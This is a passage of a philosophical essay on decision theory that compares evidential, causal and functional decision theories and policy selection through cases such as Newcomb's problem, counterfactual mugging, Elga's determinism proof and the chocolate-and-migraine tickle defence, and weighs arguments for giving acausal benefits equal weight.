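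Once the letter has arrived, paying means that you have no termites and refusing means that you do, so an evidentialist pays. Under FDT, you ask what depends on the output of your decision procedure. The letter's arrival depends on it, but the termites do not. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter came. Your expected loss is $1,000,000*t* if you are someone who refuses and $1,000(1 − *t*) more if you are someone who pays, because you then receive the letter and pay whenever the house has no termites. So under FDT you refuse.

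An evidentialist counts the absence of termites as a benefit but not the rescue that has already happened, while a functional decision theorist counts the rescue but not the absence of termites. So neither EDT nor FDT is stricter than the other about acausal benefits.

### Choosing a whole policy

In counterfactual mugging, the benefit lies in an outcome that didn't happen. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying can no longer bring you anything, and evidentialists and causalists both keep their money. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so under an updateless theory you pay.

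FDT's formula gives the same answer if you apply it without updating on what you see, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with the transparent boxes. But Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal appears below, considered FDT "still somewhat undefined" and grouped it with timeless rather than updateless theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that they prefer a version of FDT in which you choose a policy rather than a single act, though both versions give the same answers in their own cases. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where the difference probably matters. A thousand identical agents, who cannot communicate, each choose whether to volunteer at a cost of $1. If at least one volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer receives $1,000,000, while volunteers receive nothing. Each agent cares only about its own payoff. If they all have the same information and no source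 of randomness, they all act alike. They should not volunteer, because everyone would then lose $1, whereas they all get $0 if nobody volunteers.

If each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and knows it, evidentialists and causalists still do not volunteer. loops makes the same claim less confidently about followers of the version of FDT that selects single acts, because they would treat agents with different numbers as making separate decisions. Agents who choose a policy can do much better by adopting a rule such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about $999,000 to an agent who does not yet know its number.

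A thousand such rules are equally good, one for each possible volunteer. The agents coordinate only because they run the same procedure and so break the tie in the same way. If they broke it differently, there might be several volunteers or none. Replying to the post, Gurkenglas doubted that a good decision theory must be able to settle such a tie instead of tossing a coin. Choosing at random would cost fairly little here. If each agent volunteered independently with a probability of about 0.7%, the average payoff would be roughly $992,000 without any shared way to break ties.

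The designated volunteer knows that it will lose $1 and receive nothing. Its only reason to volunteer is that it would have gained from the rule if it had been someone else. loops compares the volunteer's position to losing the coin toss, and adds that an agent who already knows its number may not want to commit to FDT if the tie would be broken against it. Giving equal weight to this kind of benefit means counting benefits that you know you will never receive as fully as those your choice causes.

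| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | FDT, choosing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one | Take one |
| Psychological twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Hitchhiker, once safe | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Coin toss, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay, on the 2017 formula | Pay |
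| Numbered agents, designated volunteer | Do not volunteer | Do not volunteer | Probably do not volunteer | Volunteer |

### How to tell what would vary

The last two columns of the table depend on graphs that we drew by hand. We put an arrow from your procedure to the twin's act but none to the termites, and the recommendations follow from that placement. An agent in a new situation has to work out where the arrows go.

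A commenter called Perplexed raised this problem in 2010 under Barta's post about counting acausal consequences the same as causal ones. Perplexed thought Barta was proposing a different kind of surgery from Pearl's for counterfactuals, the suppositions about what would happen if you acted otherwise. Perplexed asked, "what kind of surgery do you advocate?", and how Barta knew when to use it instead.

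Barta replied that nothing in the post required a different kind. Barta said that timeless decision theory uses the standard surgery but assigns different probabilities to the results. An agent can keep its basic values and change only its beliefs about what goes with each act. Barta compared this to someone who reaches for an apple rather than an orange, either because she prefers apples or because she likes both equally and thinks the apple is easier to get.

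This answers the first of Perplexed's questions, and FDT's formula does use Pearl's operation unchanged. The second question remains open, because Barta gave no rule for when the probabilities should change. Yudkowsky and Soares later conceded the same gap. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had shown how to infer other kinds of subjunctive dependence. The two called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and their formula takes the graph as given.

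In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem has no solution. She is criticizing the 2017 formula, not timeless or updateless theories. To use the formula, an agent must suppose that a program gives one output when it actually gives another. jessicata calls these suppositions "computational logical counterfactuals". She thinks there are no such things, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined.

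Her argument starts from a consistent mathematical theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can prove the output of any program that halts. Suppose, in the twin case, that your procedure is a program that in fact outputs "cooperate". The axioms prove that it does, so adding the assumption that it outputs "defect" creates a contradiction. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including both that your twin defects and that she cooperates. To get the answer that FDT needs, you must decide which mathematical facts to give up along with the true output and which to keep, and logic does not determine that choice.

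Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists FDT's need for a theory of counterpossibles among its main challenges.

Yudkowsky and Soares described the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They observed that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. They also thought that an agent needs only the small part of the general theory that lets it work out how a predictor would respond to a different output, and that people already do this fairly well.

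The comparison with mathematicians helps with an agent who has not yet worked out what it will do. It helps much less with one who is almost certain of its own output, and Yudkowsky and Soares want that agent to keep imagining the alternative. The point about people is stronger, because we do often know how someone who can read us would react if we were less trustworthy. But this may be ordinary causal knowledge about how drivers respond to different kinds of passenger, which would not tell us what varies with the output of a fixed program. So, as the formula stands, jessicata's case against an exact, general rule for drawing FDT's arrows looks good to me. It does not show that the twin's choice is irrelevant to yours, since an evidentialist can count it without supposing anything impossible.

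Testing does not help directly either, because an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates this with a comic story. A robot that guarantees the shortest route takes an hour to deliver a pizza and ends up in court. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot replies that it would have taken six hours.

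One response is to do without such suppositions. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026), by the same writer, describes a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's code. The program searches through mathematical proofs and cooperates if it finds one that the opponent cooperates. It defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects before it finds a proof that it defects itself. It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a program that always defects. The link between the two players consists of proofs about what they actually do, so neither has to imagine an output that it does not give. But the program follows a fixed rule and does not compare payoffs. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it more.

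In *ACDT* (2020), Armstrong proposes that an agent learn where the arrows in its causal graph go. The agent first cuts the arrows that lead into its decision, as a causalist would. It then considers possible arrows from the decision to every other variable, including past ones, and tries to learn which graph best fits the world. It chooses as a causalist would on that graph. Armstrong takes no position on whether an extra arrow represents backward causation, a predictor or something else.

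In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would try both taking one box and taking both boxes a few times. It would forecast the results better with a graph that had an arrow from its choice to the prediction, so it would learn to take one box. It would learn to cooperate with an identical copy after finding that the two always choose alike. With the termite letter, it would discover after enough cases that its choice makes a difference to whether the letter arrives but not to whether there are termites, and it would refuse to pay. This would give Perplexed an answer, which is to add an arrow when it improves predictions.

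Armstrong says that the agent would also learn to pay in the hitchhiker case. But an arrow from the payment to the rescue is not enough, because if the agent takes into account that it has already survived, the rescue is certain whether it pays or not. Armstrong recognises a similar problem in the coin toss, where the agent has no decision to make if the coin lands heads. His remedy is to draw the arrows from the agent's policy instead of its decision, and this would work for the hitchhiker as well. The agent then has to ignore some of what it has observed, though, and it does not learn from experience with predictors that it should.

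One commenter on the proposal thought that an agent could just as well be unsure about decision theory as about causal structure, and try different theories until one gave good results. Another commenter described a related method in which the agent learns its whole model of the world. Armstrong replied that such an agent, after learning about ordinary causation, might spend a long time searching for the causal link in Newcomb's problem, though he thought this would not matter in the end.

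Armstrong's own method needs a record of past cases, and he admits that an agent using it learns slowly. Few hitchhikers could safely find out by experiment what happens to people who would refuse to pay. An agent that started with stronger assumptions, for example that similar programs behave alike, would need fewer trials, but someone would have to supply those assumptions. And some links leave no record. Armstrong imagines a Newcomb problem in which you never see the money, which may be going to a charity you support. You also cannot check that the charity or the predictor exists. An agent could come to believe in such a link only by generalising from predictors it had tested.

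## Arguments that acausal benefits deserve equal weight

Even if you trust a non-causal link, such as the one between you and your psychological twin, you still need a reason to give acausal benefits as much weight as benefits your act causes. Defenders of equal weight have appealed to what an act can guarantee, to determinism, to the wealth of people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, and to the losing bets that causalists accept.

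### Guaranteeing what you do not cause

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a huge mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and fully deterministic, and the figure facing him is his double. When Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills another. Neither throw causes the other, since each man's own arm moves his own stone. Leslie's argument runs roughly like this:

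1. If he were to throw a stone, his double would throw one too.
2. So by throwing he ensures that a second bird dies, although he does not cause its death.
3. For someone who wants a result, ensuring it is as good as causing it.
4. So the second bird's death should count for as much in his choice as the first.

Leslie insists that by throwing he ensures that his double throws, and doesn't merely gain evidence that it does. The double would throw whatever Leslie believed about it. He calls this relation *quasi-causation*. Unlike causation, it runs both ways, since the double also ensures that Leslie throws.

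Leslie then replaces the double with a computer model of himself on a screen. He and the model each have two buttons, marked CONFESS and DON'T. If both press DON'T, he gains a million minutes of freedom, and if both press CONFESS, he gains a thousand. If only he confesses, he gains 1,001,000 minutes, and if only the model confesses, he gains none. He tests the model by biting his tongue while waving his arms, and by pretending to blow his nose, then lunging for a button. The model matches him every time, so he presses DON'T.

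Suppose an actor takes the model's place, watching you and trying to press the same button. Your press now causes his. If he succeeds 92% of the time, DON'T is worth 920,000 minutes on average and CONFESS is worth 81,000, so a causalist presses DON'T as well. Leslie thinks you have just as good a reason to press DON'T when a model matches you 92% of the time, whether the mismatches come from an unsteady power supply or from a crude model. In Newcomb's problem he would take one box even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. The comparison with the actor is an argument for *equal* weight because the two cases have the same probabilities and prizes, and differ only in whether your press causes the other one.

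Lewis had used replicas to reach the opposite conclusion. He held that betraying your partner is rational however alike you are, and however sure you both are of deciding alike, because your partner will betray you or not regardless of what you do. Leslie answers that this treats the two choices as unconnected. Lewis would agree that they are connected, but would deny that the connection lets one prisoner affect the other.

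A causalist can also deny that the double would throw if Leslie did. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that, on Lewis's account of such conditionals, you imagine a world that matches ours until just before the act and then departs from it through a tiny violation of the laws. Suppose Leslie in fact keeps his stone. If a tiny violation in his half of the universe made him throw, nothing in the other half would change, so the double would still keep his. Leslie instead holds the symmetry fixed and lets the past vary. His argument therefore depends on a view about what would vary with your choice that a causalist need not share.

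The story is still persuasive, and Neal has a causal explanation for this. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, you could not tell whether you were the simulation. As with the transparent boxes, leaving the thousand might then cause the real player to find a million, so Neal concludes that CDT favours taking one box. A merely good predictor would not need a simulation, and Neal would then take both boxes. If he is right, Leslie cannot extend his verdict from perfect replicas to crude ones, because only the perfect ones bring a causal benefit.

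*Can you control the past?*, a later essay, drops the mirror universe and uses as its main example a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same deterministic software with exactly the same inputs. Each copy can in some sense write on the other's whiteboard, light-years away, by writing on its own. Neal's explanation is harder to apply here, because each copy is a real player and knows it.

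Leslie limited what an act can ensure. If two people each swallow twenty aspirins, one hoping for a cure and the other for death, neither ensures what the other does, because their acts do not come from similar natures. Leslie also held that your act does not ensure the hidden causes behind it. If a gene led people both to smoke and to fall ill, you would not give your identical twin the illness by smoking. But in a deterministic universe, it is hard to see why your act should ensure what your double does but not the past causes of the act itself. If you throw a stone, the past must have been such as to lead to your throwing it, and this is as certain as anything about the double.

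### Choices that the past has settled

Gary Drescher accepted that consequence. His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) begins with a simulated world in which a program fixes every event in advance. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It does better if it works out what would happen on each side and moves towards the fruit. Drescher concludes that acting for the sake of an outcome need not be futile, even when the outcome cannot be altered.

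Drescher then defines a property of the whole universe at a moment. The universe has the property if its state and the laws of physics imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. If he would like the universe to have had this property a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand. He neither changes the past nor causes it, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about whether the universe had the property as about whether he raises his hand, since the laws and the starting state settled both. If he kept his hand down because the past is unalterable, he would be making the same mistake as an agent who ignores the fruit because the program has already fixed where it will go. Drescher likewise thinks that the contents of Newcomb's opaque box being unalterable is no reason to give up on the million.

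Causalists can agree with most of this. Drescher's example removes one bad reason for taking both boxes, that the contents of the box are already settled, but causalists have a better reason, that your choice does nothing to settle them. The simulated agent's deliberation helps bring it to the fruit, while raising a hand contributes nothing to the state of the universe a billion years earlier. Drescher grants this difference, so he needs the further premise that what matters to choice is what would be the case if you acted, whether or not you would cause it. In the talk he supports this premise with examples but gives no theory of the relation between an act and what would be the case, though he says that his book *Good and Real* sketches one.

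In Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a character called Suzie must take one of two bets on *P*, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2. She believes that the past determines her choice but that she is still free.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, and Suzie cannot affect what happened yesterday, so a causalist takes Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1. She therefore believes she is choosing between a certain loss and a certain gain, and Ahmed thinks she should take the gain.

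Ahmed's case requires far more weight than Newcomb's problem does. On the sliding scale, where *w* multiplies the acausal part of an act's value, Bet 1 leads by $9 in CEV and Bet 2 leads by $11 in its acausal part. Suzie should take Bet 2 only if *w* is above 9/11, or about 0.82. If we change the $10 stakes to $*X*, the condition becomes

$$w>\frac{X-1}{X+1}.$$

With stakes of $1,000, *w* has to exceed 0.998. Bet 2 still wins her $1 and Bet 1 still loses her $1, because she is certain not to win or lose the larger sums. Anyone who thinks she should take Bet 2 however large *X* is must therefore give the acausal part full weight, at least when the past determines the act.

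### Elga's proof and two replies

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a proof that covers every theory on which an act's value is its expected value on the supposition that you perform it. These theories include EDT, the standard versions of CDT, and weighted mixtures of the two, so the trouble does not come from one faulty version of CDT.

Let *D* be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose you think *D* more likely than not. Let *H* be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with those laws, implies that you now raise your hand. Elga describes two problems. In the first, you bet that *D* is true by raising your hand, or that it is false by keeping your hand down. Raising it seems obviously right. In the second, you receive a large prize *M* if *H* is true and a small prize *T* if you keep your hand down.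 This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a causalist keeps her hand down.

The letters in this table are the probabilities of each combination on the supposition that you perform the act:

| | *H* and *D* | *H*, not *D* | *D*, not *H* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Keep it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros mark contradictions. If *H* and *D* are both true, for example, your hand goes up.

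No theory of this kind can favor both raising your hand in the bet on the laws and keeping it down in the Newcomb problem however small *T* is relative to *M*. Raising your hand is the better bet on the laws only if *a* is greater than *d* + *f*. In the Newcomb problem, raising your hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*. Keeping it down is better however small *T* is relative to *M* only if *a* + *b* is no greater than *d*. In that case *a* is no greater than *d* either, so it cannot be greater than *d* + *f*.

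Evidentialists can accept the result, because they already raise their hands in the Newcomb problem. Causalists have to give up either one of the two verdicts or the whole family of theories. Elga, a causalist, thinks each option is viable but has drawbacks, and he wishes he did not have to choose.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the proof assumes the same probabilities in both problems. A causalist's probabilities can shift while she deliberates. As she leans towards an act, she becomes more confident that a good predictor foresaw it. Fusco treats the laws of nature as such a predictor.

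Suppose you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start 75% confident that she expected you to stay, staying has a causal expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. As you settle on staying, you become more confident that she expected it, so staying looks better still. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better at every stage of your deliberation. You can therefore begin both problems with the same beliefs but hold different ones by the time you act, because you settle on staying in the first and going in the second. Fusco argues that, in the same way, a causalist can bet on the laws and still keep her hand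 down in Elga's Newcomb problem.

This answers the proof as Elga states it, but he has a second result that needs only one decision problem. A causalist wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed, so supposing either act should leave the probabilities of *H* and *D* unchanged. In the table, that requires *a* + *b* = *d* and *a* = *e*. The bottom row adds up to 1, so 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, and *a* cannot exceed one half. But *a* is then the probability of *D*, which you think is more likely than not. Changing your beliefs between problems does not remove this conflict. Fusco's reply also does not help Suzie, because Bet 1 stays $9 ahead whatever she comes to believe about yesterday.

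Kment proposes a middle view, on which you hold fixed everything that your decision does not causally affect, as causalists do, but evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. The past and the laws determine what Suzie does, so if she assumes that they allow her to take Bet 1, she must assume that they make her take it. On that assumption, *P* is false and Bet 1 loses. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 wins. The rule agrees with EDT when facts outside your influence determine your act, and with CDT when you are sure that they do not. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the two, in which EDT's weight is the probability that such facts determine your act, given that they are compatible with it.

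In effect, Kment sets *w* by your confidence in determinism. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate with or without determinism, and you are equally likely to take one box or both, so you think the million is equally likely to be there or not. If you are sure that nothing determines your act, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are sure that something does, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. On Kment's view, you should then take one box if you give determinism a probability above about 0.2%. The view is a compromise in theory, but few people should take both boxes under it, because few are that confident that their choices are undetermined.

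The view also implies an awkward jump in the values of your options. Suppose the past gives you a 99.99% chance of doing whatever you end up doing. The values stay at $500,000 and $501,000. If the past instead guarantees what you do, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the probabilities these values depend on jump too, because a guarantee makes all but one of your acts incompatible with the past. This explains the jump, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that a difference of one in ten thousand should be worth almost half a million dollars.

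James Joyce, a causalist, responds to Ahmed differently. According to Kment, Joyce holds that you face no real choice if the past determines your act, so you should consider only the possibility that it does not. Kment objects with an example in which you are almost certain that determinism is true and must bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins you $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses you $1,000,000 if it is true and wins you $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win $1.

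Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend CDT with a rule that you ignore an outcome of an act if you are certain the act could lead to it only by breaking the laws of nature. Suzie then ignores winning Bet 1 and losing Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. Kment answers with bets that also depend on a coin tossed yesterday with a 40% chance of heads. The first bet wins if *P* is true or the coin landed heads, and the second wins if *P* is true and it landed tails. Each act can now lead to either outcome lawfully, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing and recommends the first bet. But if Suzie takes the first bet, *P* is false and she wins only 40% of the time, while the second would win 60% of the time. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory even recommends taking both boxes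 in every version of Newcomb's problem.

I think these cases are the best evidence for equal weight, but only for choices that the agent believes the past has settled. They do not show that benefits from an evidential link between two strangers deserve equal weight.

### The winnings of one-boxers

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out an argument from average winnings that he takes from Ahmed and Price:

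1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So anyone who follows CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If their argument works, it supports giving acausal benefits full weight, because average winnings equal evidential expected value, which counts those benefits in full. Suppose the transparent box holds $900,000, the opaque box holds $1 million or nothing, and the predictor is 99% accurate. One-boxers still win $80,000 more on average than two-boxers.

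Causalists reply that the predictor has rigged the game to reward irrational people. Drescher compares this to an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. He finds the reply suspect because the student does not know about the rigging, while a player in Newcomb's problem does and can take it into account. But a causalist who knew how the exam worked would give wrong answers, since that would cause her to get marks. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the boxes by the time she learns how they work, so her choice can only cause her to gain or lose $1,000. Drescher's answer therefore works only if taking the rigging into account can include acting for a million dollars that you do not cause to be there, which causalists deny.

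Weatherson raises a different objection, describing a game in which evidentialists foreseeably end up poorer. You see how a fair coin lands, but a Demon does not. You announce "Up" or "Down", and the Demon, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what you would announce for heads and for tails. If he expects the same word either way, or if you surprise him, he guesses at random.

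After heads, Up pays you 40 if he guesses heads and 400 if he guesses tails, while Down pays nothing. Everyone therefore chooses Up. After tails, Up pays 40 if he guesses heads and 28 if he guesses tails, while Down pays 0 and 44. Once we average over his random guesses, your choice after tails looks like this:

| After tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | 34 | 40 |
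| Choose Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the Demon's prediction is almost certainly right, an evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down. Her announcement then reveals how the coin landed, and she receives 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. Neither act dominates, so causalists disagree about what to do. A causalist who follows Gallow's version of CDT compares the row sums, 74 for Up and 66 for Down. She chooses Up every time, so the Demon has to guess, and she averages 127.

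Weatherson does not think this refutes EDT. Lowering the 400 payoff to anything between 0 and 60 makes evidentialists the richer group, even though that payoff arises only after heads and the two theories differ only after tails. He concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently appeal to average winnings, because winnings show which theory would have been best to adopt beforehand, not which act is best now.

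He exempts theories that already judge acts in that way. If you choose a whole policy in advance, you announce Up every time when the large payoff is 400, and you switch to Down after tails when that payoff falls below 60. You therefore do at least as well as either group. So I think the argument from returns supports choosing a policy more than it supports EDT. If so, it also supports paying the driver who has already rescued you, although EDT gives the benefit of that rescue no weight.

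### Bets that lose on average

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists miss a gain. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which they pay for an expected loss. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A predictor who is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy.

If you buy a box for $1, there is a 75% chance that the predictor foresaw it and left that box empty. You can expect to find $0.75 in it, so you lose $0.25 on average. A causalist still buys one. The predictor expects the buyer to take at most one box, so at least one of the two boxes holds $3. The causalist's unconditional probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one box has a probability of at least one half. Because buying that box does not affect what is in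 it, the causalist values it at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it.

A buyer whom nobody could predict really would gain that much. If you chose by tossing a coin whose result the predictor could not foresee, your box would be full at least half the time. The causalist knows that she is predictable, but her calculation of CEV leaves this out when she compares buying with not buying.

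Further deliberation does not help her. As she settles on the left box, she becomes more confident that it is empty and the right one is full, so she switches, and then the left one looks better. If she settles on buying neither, both boxes look full and she wants to buy. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, calls this decision-instability. He argues that risk-aversion can explain why causalists would play safe in several unstable cases. A buyer who dislikes gambles might well refuse an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. Solomon accepts that risk-aversion cannot explain all of CDT's problems.

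A second version, described in Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, adds an earlier stage in which you may pay $0.20 to avoid the offer altogether. A causalist can foresee that she will buy a box if she gets the chance and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She loses $0.20 for certain, although she could have kept her money by declining both to pay the fee and to buy a box. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss over time a *diachronic Dutch book*.

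Evidentialists can also end up paying to restrain their future selves, as in a two-step case by Ian Wells that Weatherson cites. Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair because the evidentialist and the causalist begin with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that their beliefs also differ in Newcomb's problem, where the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one. The single offer is therefore better evidence against CDT than the two-stage version, because it does not depend on a conflict between an agent and her later self.

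The weight *w* that she must give to acausal losses in order to refuse depends on how likely she is to buy. Suppose she is equally likely to buy either box and that the predictor's mistakes always pick the other one. Buying then has a CEV of $0.50 and an EEV of −$0.25, so its acausal part is −$0.75, and she refuses if *w* is above two thirds. She needs a higher weight if she has already settled on refusing. Suppose the predictor is also right 75% of the time about people who refuse, with mistakes split evenly between the boxes. Each box is then full with a probability of 0.875, buying has a CEV of $1.625, and she keeps refusing only if *w* is above 0.867.

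These numbers depend on the price. At $0.80 a box, she loses only $0.05 on average by buying, and even the agent who is equally likely to buy either box needs a weight above 0.93 to refuse. As the price falls towards $0.75, the weight she needs rises towards 1. One such offer shows only that she must give some weight to the evidence her own choice provides about the box. She must give that evidence full weight to refuse every offer of this kind that loses money on average.

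A causalist might count acausal losses but not acausal gains. She would turn down a purchase if choosing it were evidence that it was bad, but would never act for the sake of good news. However, the same acausal difference between two acts can be a gain or a loss, depending on which act she expects to choose. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, someone who is sure she will take one box would lose $980,000 acausally by taking both, while someone who is sure she will take both would gain that amount by taking one. If losses count in full and gains count for nothing, each should do whatever she already expected to do, although they face the same predictor and the same prizes.

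## The objection that an acausal benefit is only good news

Lewis explained why causalists refuse to act for the sake of good news. He thought evidentialists confuse how glad you would be to learn that you had done something with how much good it would do. *Egan and Agents* quotes his remark that non-causal decision theory "endorses the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". Under that policy, you give up something good because giving it up is a favourable sign, although it does nothing to prevent the evil you fear.

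Evidentialists accept part of this description. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that you will make better decisions if you think about what they reveal instead of what they cause. But he would call someone an "ostrich" only if she tampered with her own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes her think everything is fantastic. EDT gives you no reason to take the pill, because you calculate EEV with your current probabilities, and by those probabilities people who take the pill are no better off than anyone else. So Lewis's charge has to be that evidentialists give something up for *accurate* evidence of good fortune, even though doing so does nothing to improve their fortune.

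### Chocolate and migraine

Huw Price described a simple test case in 1991. Doctors discover that a hidden "pre-migrainous state" first makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. The chocolate itself does not cause the migraine. Price called this good news for chocolate lovers who suffer from migraine, because they have no reason to give chocolate up.

Suppose that the pleasure of eating chocolate is worth 5 to a man called Coco and that a migraine is worth −100. Suppose also that he has an 80% chance of a migraine given that he eats and a 20% chance given that he abstains. Then

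$$\mathrm{EEV}(\text{eat})=5-80=-75,\qquad \mathrm{EEV}(\text{abstain})=-20.$$

By these figures, an evidentialist abstains. A causalist eats, because eating is 5 better whether or not Coco is in the hidden state. Abstaining is 60 better acausally, so even a modest weight *w* on acausal benefits favors abstaining, as long as *w* is above 5/60, or about 0.08.

Hardly anyone thinks that Coco should abstain, though many people would take one box in Newcomb's problem. This may be because a good predictor foresees your choice whatever your reasons for it, while the hidden state influences the choice only by giving people an appetite for chocolate. If Coco abstains because he has calculated EEV, it is unclear why his abstaining should suggest that he lacks the state. Price defended EDT by questioning whether Coco is justified in thinking that a migraine is unlikely if he abstains.

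*Egan and Agents* accepts Coco's probabilities and changes EDT instead. Whether or not Coco is in the hidden state, one of the two acts he is comparing would be misleading evidence about his condition. In such cases, the paper proposes pretending that the state is equally probable given each act. If Coco sets both probabilities at 50%, eating is worth −45 and abstaining −50, so he eats. But someone who does the same in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes, so the proposal removes all acausal benefits from the calculation, including the million.

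### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidentialists need no such remedy. Before Coco decides, he can feel whether he craves chocolate. Suppose he does, and 80% of people with the craving are in the hidden state, whether or not they eat. Eating is then worth −75 and abstaining −80, so an evidentialist eats. Coco already has the bad news from his craving, and his choice is no further evidence about the hidden state. Philosophers call the craving a "tickle" and this argument the tickle defence.

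In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) applies the defence to a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Once you take the urge to smoke into account, smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene. Jeffrey proposed a similar remedy, *ratifiability*, in which you evaluate each act on the supposition that you have already decided what to do. If the evidence comes from the decision itself, carrying out the decision adds no more.

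Gallow agrees that a tickle can remove the correlation, but gives three reasons why it may not:

1. You may not be able to tell by introspection what your own probabilities and desires are.
2. Even if you can, you may not know how they will determine your choice. The choice can then still tell you something new.
3. You may choose without reflecting at all. EDT can still serve as a standard for judging whether your choice was rational, even if you were not following it.

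The last reason depends on treating EDT as a standard for judging anyone's acts. Gallow admits that it may not apply to an evidentialist who understands the theory differently. The other two reasons apply even to people who try to follow EDT, since few of us know ourselves well enough to predict every choice we make.

The tickle defence is also awkward for anyone who wants to give acausal benefits equal weight, because where it succeeds, your act has no acausal gain or loss to weigh. Eells thought it succeeded in Newcomb's problem too, and that an evidentialist should take both boxes. To eat the chocolate and still take one box, you need a tickle that reveals everything relevant about the migraine but not about the prediction. That is possible if the hidden state influences your choice only through cravings, while the predictor can foresee how you will respond to your cravings.

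### A case without a predictor

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it. People still disagree about the right answer to the problem, and you can take one box for reasons that have nothing to do with news. FDT's formula is the same as CEV's, except that the prediction counts as something your decision procedure influences. Under Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, you do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the beginning of your life, before anyone made a prediction, which here is to take one box.

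Isaacs and Levinstein therefore looked for a case where an evidentialist acts foolishly and followers of these other theories need not. A man called John is a prisoner, and his captors proceed as follows:

1. They toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him.
2. In each of two rounds, they show him a coloured light. After tails it is red with a probability of 90% and otherwise green. After heads it is red with a probability of 10%.
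3. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red too. Paying in the second round does nothing.
4. After each choice, they erase his memory of it.

John sees a red light. He does not know which round he is in, but he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. Paying cannot affect the coin, so he should keep his dollar.

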